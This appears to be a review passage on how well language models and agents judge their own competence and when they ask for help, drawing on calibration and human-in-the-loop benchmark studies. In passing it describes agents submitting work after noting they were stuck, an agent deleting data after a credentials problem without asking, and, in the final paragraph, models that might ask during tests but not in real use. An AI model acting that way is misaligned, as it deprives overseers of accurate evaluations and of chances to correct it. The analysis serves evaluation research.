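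People were clearly better calibrated than the models, but it is less clear that they had better resolution. When people were 100% sure, they were right 81% of the time, and when they were 50% sure, they were right 54% of the time. A 10-point fall in confidence therefore went with a fall in accuracy of about 5 points for people, compared with about 25 points for GPT-4o and o1. Sun and colleagues call this a stark case of the Dunning–Kruger effect, because the models' overconfidence grows as their confidence falls. But the steep slope also means that an error is much more likely after even a small drop in a model's confidence. An outsider could use this by sending answers for review whenever confidence falls below a very high threshold. How many errors that would catch depends on how often the model's confidence drops.

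*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz competition to test how well people and AI models judge when to answer and when to wait. Seventeen teams of trivia players and three models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral-7B) heard clues that gradually got easier, and could interrupt at any point to answer. GPT-4 and GPT-4o interrupted with wrong answers much more often than the human teams did, especially on the harder early clues. The best quarter of the teams had more than twice the best model's rate of correct interruptions.

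The contest put the models at a disadvantage. The question writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses while writing, and their instructions encouraged clues that drew confident wrong answers from it. Sung and colleagues also set each model's threshold for interrupting in advance, using ordinary quiz questions. Koriat found that people's confidence also misleads them on questions that most people answer incorrectly. The result therefore shows that models can be badly overconfident on questions designed to mislead them, but not that they are as overconfident on typical questions.

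Models did better at predicting American football results. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared 502 people with ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard during the 2023–24 season. After predicting a week's games, each person and model estimated how many of their predictions would be right.

| | Right predictions | Own estimate | Average error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
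| People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points |
| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points |

With about 14 games a week, a forecaster who knew her long-run success rate exactly would still misjudge her weekly success rate by about 10 percentage points on average, so ChatGPT did about as well as possible by giving nearly the same estimate every week. Football may also suit models unusually well. Cash and colleagues point out that people judge their answers partly by how hard they felt to recall, a cue that models presumably lack, but people can't use that cue when predicting games that haven't been played. Their full set of studies also covered trivia and other tasks, and Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that overconfidence appeared in successive versions of the chatbots over two years.

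### Whether weaker models overestimate themselves more

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, Mistral and Phi-3, on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The weaker models overestimated their performance most. The models also overestimated it more in languages where they did badly, such as COBOL and Prolog. The paper describes both results as the Dunning–Kruger pattern and leaves open whether the cause is cognitive or statistical.

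Regression to the mean affects both comparisons, because the paper calculates overestimation from each model's accuracy and then compares it with that same accuracy. Asking each model many questions reduces the effect of luck on its score. But if every model stated 85% confidence regardless of its ability, the weakest would still overestimate itself most, even with no special defect in judging its own ability.

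One of the paper's extra checks makes this problem worse. To get more "participants", the check used repeated samples from the same model with the randomness turned up, and the paper reports that the pattern was strongest there. But samples from one model share the same ability, so the differences between their scores are mostly luck. The pattern should therefore be weakest in this check if it is a real effect of ability, and strongest if it is an artefact of luck.

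The paper's main correlations aren't useful evidence either. They show that overestimation rises with performance (.775), which contradicts the headline finding, perhaps because the paper seems to measure overestimation as the difference between two kinds of confidence. The figures for models are also identical to those for languages, including a p-value that is plausible for 37 languages but would be impossible with six models.

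*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Don Moore of Moore and Healy, provides a better test. On five question sets, it compared the confidence of 11 models with their accuracy. The sixth set, LifeEval, asked about life expectancy. Given a person's sex and current age, each model guessed how old the person would be at death and stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true chance, which removes luck from the scores.

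On the hardest version, with a margin of one year, the models were overconfident. Their average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, with average confidence of 80.5% and a true chance of 92.0%. People show the same reversal between hard and easy tasks. Michael and colleagues attribute this to regression, because confidence is a noisy signal that moves less than accuracy does. The table shows how much overconfidence rose with difficulty. A value of 0 means confidence fell as much as accuracy did, and 1 means confidence did not change with difficulty.

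| Model | Average confidence | Average true chance | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.05 |

Claude Haiku 3 stated about the same confidence however hard the question was. Two reasoning models (trained to work through a problem before answering), Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, showed almost none of the effect, so a language model isn't necessarily most overconfident where it is weakest. But the difficulty of these questions is easy to see, since a one-year margin is obviously harder to hit than a 20-year one. A coding agent facing an unfamiliar bug gets no such hint. Across all the question sets, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, and they were especially overconfident about logic puzzles and spotting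 fabricated answers.

### Whose ability a model's confidence describes

A model might identify its mistakes fairly well just by recognising which questions are hard for language models in general. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether models know anything more specific about themselves. They asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six sets, and compared the models in pairs. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

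Suppose two models are equally accurate but miss different questions, and each predicts whether it will answer a question correctly. If the predictions reflect each model's own abilities, the first model should do better than the second on questions where only the first predicts success. If the predictions reflect only how hard the questions are in general, and the first model predicts success more readily, it will do no better than the second on those questions.

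Moran and Whiting measured how closely differences in confidence between models matched differences in their performance, using a correlation that is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. It averaged .037 on general knowledge questions and .025 on olympiad mathematics, and the link disappeared when they compared only models of similar accuracy. On another set of mathematics problems, the correlation was .072 and remained when they made the same comparison. But it came from pairs of a reasoning model and an ordinary one. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it before saying yes.

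Moran and Whiting discount those cases because they wanted to know whether a model can assess its abilities without using them. But a model deciding whether to escalate can reasonably try the problem first, as doctors do when they work out a diagnosis before deciding whether to phone someone. The test's yes-or-no format is also coarse. Nobody has run the same test on people, whose doubts must also depend partly on how hard a question is for everyone.

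In six of seven comparisons, the average judgement of all the models was better than a model's own repeated judgements at predicting whether that model would succeed. On general knowledge, Claude 3 Haiku's own judgements had an AUROC of 0.622, compared with 0.750 for the group's. Some of that advantage arises because averaging removes noise. Still, a model whose confidence mostly tracks general difficulty will refer questions that most models find hard for review and answer the ones that look easy itself, so it will miss the gaps that are peculiar to it.

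The models' written reasoning contained useful signs of doubt that their answers did not reflect. Moran and Whiting fitted a simple statistical model to features of the question and the reasoning, such as length and words like "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". For Gemini Flash on legal questions, the statistical model predicted success with an AUROC of 0.788, while Gemini's own yes-or-no judgements scored 0.474, slightly worse than chance. In cases like this, an outsider reading the reasoning could choose what to review better than the AI model does.

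Resolution also varies widely by subject. One of the 33 models in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) had a respectable overall AUROC of 0.712, but it scored 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science, where its confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On 108 medical questions in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.919 and the smaller GPT-5-nano only 0.644. But GPT-4.1-nano, an older small model, reached 0.873, so size and age alone don't explain the differences. The medical results rest on few questions, and the strongest models made too few mistakes for a good test.

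### Agents that predict their own success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered each model nine programming contracts, one at a time, which it could accept or decline. A success earned $1, a failure lost $1, and declining cost nothing, so a model should accept any contract it was more likely than not to complete. The researchers chose contracts so that the model could complete about half of them, which meant that accepting all nine would earn nothing on average.

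All the models overestimated their chances of success, but their choices were roughly rational given those estimates. In the terms used for people, the fault was mainly in monitoring (judging how likely they were to succeed) rather than control (acting on that judgment).

Experience helped some models. After each contract it accepted, a model learned whether it had succeeded. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut the share it accepted to about half by the fifth contract and made a growing profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost none. Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious overall, but it got no better at telling which contracts it could complete.

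Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models to estimate their chances of success after every step of a longer programming task. Only four (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with its reasoning turned off) were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the first step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as the task went on.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one copy of each model attempt 100 difficult programming tasks and another copy estimate the chance of success. The second copy gave its estimate before the attempt in one version of the test and after seeing the finished code in another. In a third version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

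| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction after seeing the code | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after seeing the code | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Seeing the code made the predictions slightly worse, if anything. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code distracts from how hard the task is. In one example, the copy that had seen only the task gave a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main risk. The copy that had seen the finished code gave 82%, and the code failed. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, but all the figures are low.

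In the ordinary review, 72% of the predictions for failed tasks gave a 70% or higher chance of success. A rule that sent anything below 70% to a person would therefore have caught only 28% of the failures, compared with 55% when the models were told to look for bugs. The paper doesn't report how often the rule would have flagged successful tasks. However, the instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by the same amount for good and bad code, so for that model it would have increased referrals without better selecting the failures. The other two models' estimates fell more for bad code than for good code, but neither difference was statistically significant.

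When copies monitored the work in progress, their confidence usually fell, the opposite of what happened with the Claude Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' study. Differences in the tasks and models may explain this, but models may also judge work more leniently when it is presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as theirs than when it was presented as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence rose from close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's to as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's.

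### Stopping to ask

A prediction of failure is useful only if the agent acts on it. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask when they need to. They removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. In one task, for example, agents had to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races without being told how short a stop had to be. Agents could ask a simulated colleague questions. It supplied the missing information if the question was about one of the gaps, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

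| | Gaps the agent asked about | Questions that concerned a gap | Tasks solved with full information | Tasks solved when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 86% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 89% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 91% | 39% |
| **Programming tasks** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 24% | 57% | 67% | 2% |
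| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 52% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 48% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35% | 26% | 69% | 9% |

The first column is the hit rate, the share of gaps the model asked about. Subtracting the second column from 100% gives the share of its questions that were false alarms. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps, but 46% of its questions were irrelevant. In the programming tasks, it asked about roughly a third of the gaps, and nearly three-quarters of its questions were irrelevant.

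The agents look worse in the last column than in the first because a task averages nearly four gaps, and an agent has to fill them all to succeed. Even an agent with a 90% chance of catching each gap, independent of the others, would fill every gap in only about two-thirds of tasks. Trinh and colleagues assume that an experienced engineer would stop and ask, which is plausible, but they didn't give engineers the test.

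The agents failed in different ways. The GPT models usually continued on a wrong assumption without detecting that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 more often detected a problem but did nothing about it. In 45% of the failures that the researchers' AI judge attributed to a poor fit with the request, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway. These are failures of monitoring and control, respectively, and the PocketOS agent's confession could not show which had occurred. Reasoning written before the agent acts is better evidence of this than an explanation written afterwards.

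Newer models ask clarifying questions more often, but not much more accurately. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operated a computer for simulated users who sometimes left requirements unsaid. On the information tasks, where most of the omissions were, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the agents asked in total, only 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest were unrelated to the requirements.

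The agents asked somewhat more often when a request was difficult for them. On information tasks, they asked in 7.5% of cases when they also failed the original version of the request, and in 2.9% when they passed it. Like the candidates in the Canadian medical exam, they did not signal most of their difficulties, but the two tests are too different to show whether people or agents are better at this.

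A direct instruction had a far larger effect. On tasks that involved taking an action, the agents asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the action first, and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead. This suggests that a rule about when to ask has more effect than an agent's own judgement, although the agents still failed to ask in about a fifth of cases where the user wanted a review.

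The best evidence from ordinary use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The commonest reasons for stopping were:

| Reason | Share of stops |
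|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Anthropic takes the increase in how often Claude asks on more complex tasks as a sign that it is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty. It warns that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. Complex tasks also contain more decisions, so the rate could rise even if the agent chose when to ask at random. The data don't show how many of the decisions it made without asking were wrong, so we can't calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate from them. A count of stops also leaves out cases like the PocketOS deletion, in which an agent had a credentials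 problem and didn't ask.

### What may not carry over from people

*Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, from the Association for Psychological Science, concludes, based only on stated confidence, that people and language models have similar weaknesses. Both are overconfident, and their confidence is only modestly good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But the same weakness can have different causes and remedies in an AI model than in a person.

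One difference from people is that developers can retrain a model and change every copy at once. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trained several models to judge their own answers and raised each one's AUROC to about 0.75, from 0.60 in one case. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for a question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for a useless or repeated one. On those numbers alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a one in four chance of being useful, so the reward works like the referral rule. The model got better at finding gaps and avoiding pointless questions. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, though each test used only 30 new tasks.

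A simpler way to improve calibration alone is to rescale a model's predictions to fit its past results. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2-Codex and reduced the average gap between its predictions and its success rate to about one percentage point. But with an AUROC of 0.58, most of the rescaled predictions must be close to 35%, the share of tasks the model solved, so they would do little to help someone decide which pieces of code to check.

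Training on human feedback damaged GPT-4's calibration, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), possibly because such training tends to favour confident responses. Prompts can also change a model's confidence. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that telling GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B to answer as an expert or as a layman changed their stated confidence in stereotyped ways but not their accuracy. A company that prompts its agent to act as a senior engineer may therefore be changing how often it asks for help. The easy geography quiz had a similar effect on people, but a prompt affects every conversation that uses it.

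A second opinion is also worth less when it comes from a copy of the same model. If two reviewers each miss half of the errors independently, only a quarter get past both, but if they always miss the same errors, half still get through and the second reviewer catches nothing new. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, a copy that reviewed finished code could barely tell good work from bad. A fresh copy may avoid models' bias towards their own answers, but it has the same gaps in its knowledge.

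Using a different model is of limited help because models often fail on the same questions. In Moran and Whiting's general knowledge set, a single factor accounted for about 68% of the variation in which questions the models got right. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, three models predicted before each programming task whether they would succeed. All three made the same prediction in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. This agreement is weaker evidence of shared blind spots than it appears, because models that predict success on nearly every task will usually agree.

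In Sun and colleagues' study, the questions that made people unsure were almost unrelated to those that lowered the models' confidence (a correlation of .08). A person is therefore a more promising reviewer of a model's work than a copy of the model, as long as the person forms an independent view. When participants saw a model's answer, their accuracy rose by about 6 points, but their overconfidence roughly doubled from about 4 points. When they also saw the model's confidence, their overconfidence nearly tripled, and they were no more accurate than with the answer alone. An agent that asks a person to check its work might get a better check if it doesn't tell them how confident it is.

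Another difference is that a medical trainee may keep quiet to protect her credibility, while an agent has no career to damage. Its training can still discourage it from asking. Moran and Whiting point out that when training rewards only correct answers, admitting uncertainty always earns nothing, while a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average. A model trained this way should guess every time. Developers can remove this deterrent by changing the reward, whereas a hospital can't easily stop a trainee from worrying about what her colleagues think.

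Finally, agents may ask more often in tests than in use. People also behave differently when watched, but a benchmark's format can reveal that it is a test, for instance by including a tool whose only purpose is to ask a human. A model that has learned to recognise tests could ask during them and continue without asking in real use, with or without anything like an intention to deceive. Anthropic's figures come from real use but don't show which of the decisions made without asking were wrong. The gaps in HiL-Bench's tasks are all known, but the tasks are artificial. Measuring an agent's judgement in use requires checking a random sample of the work it completed without asking, as it does for people.
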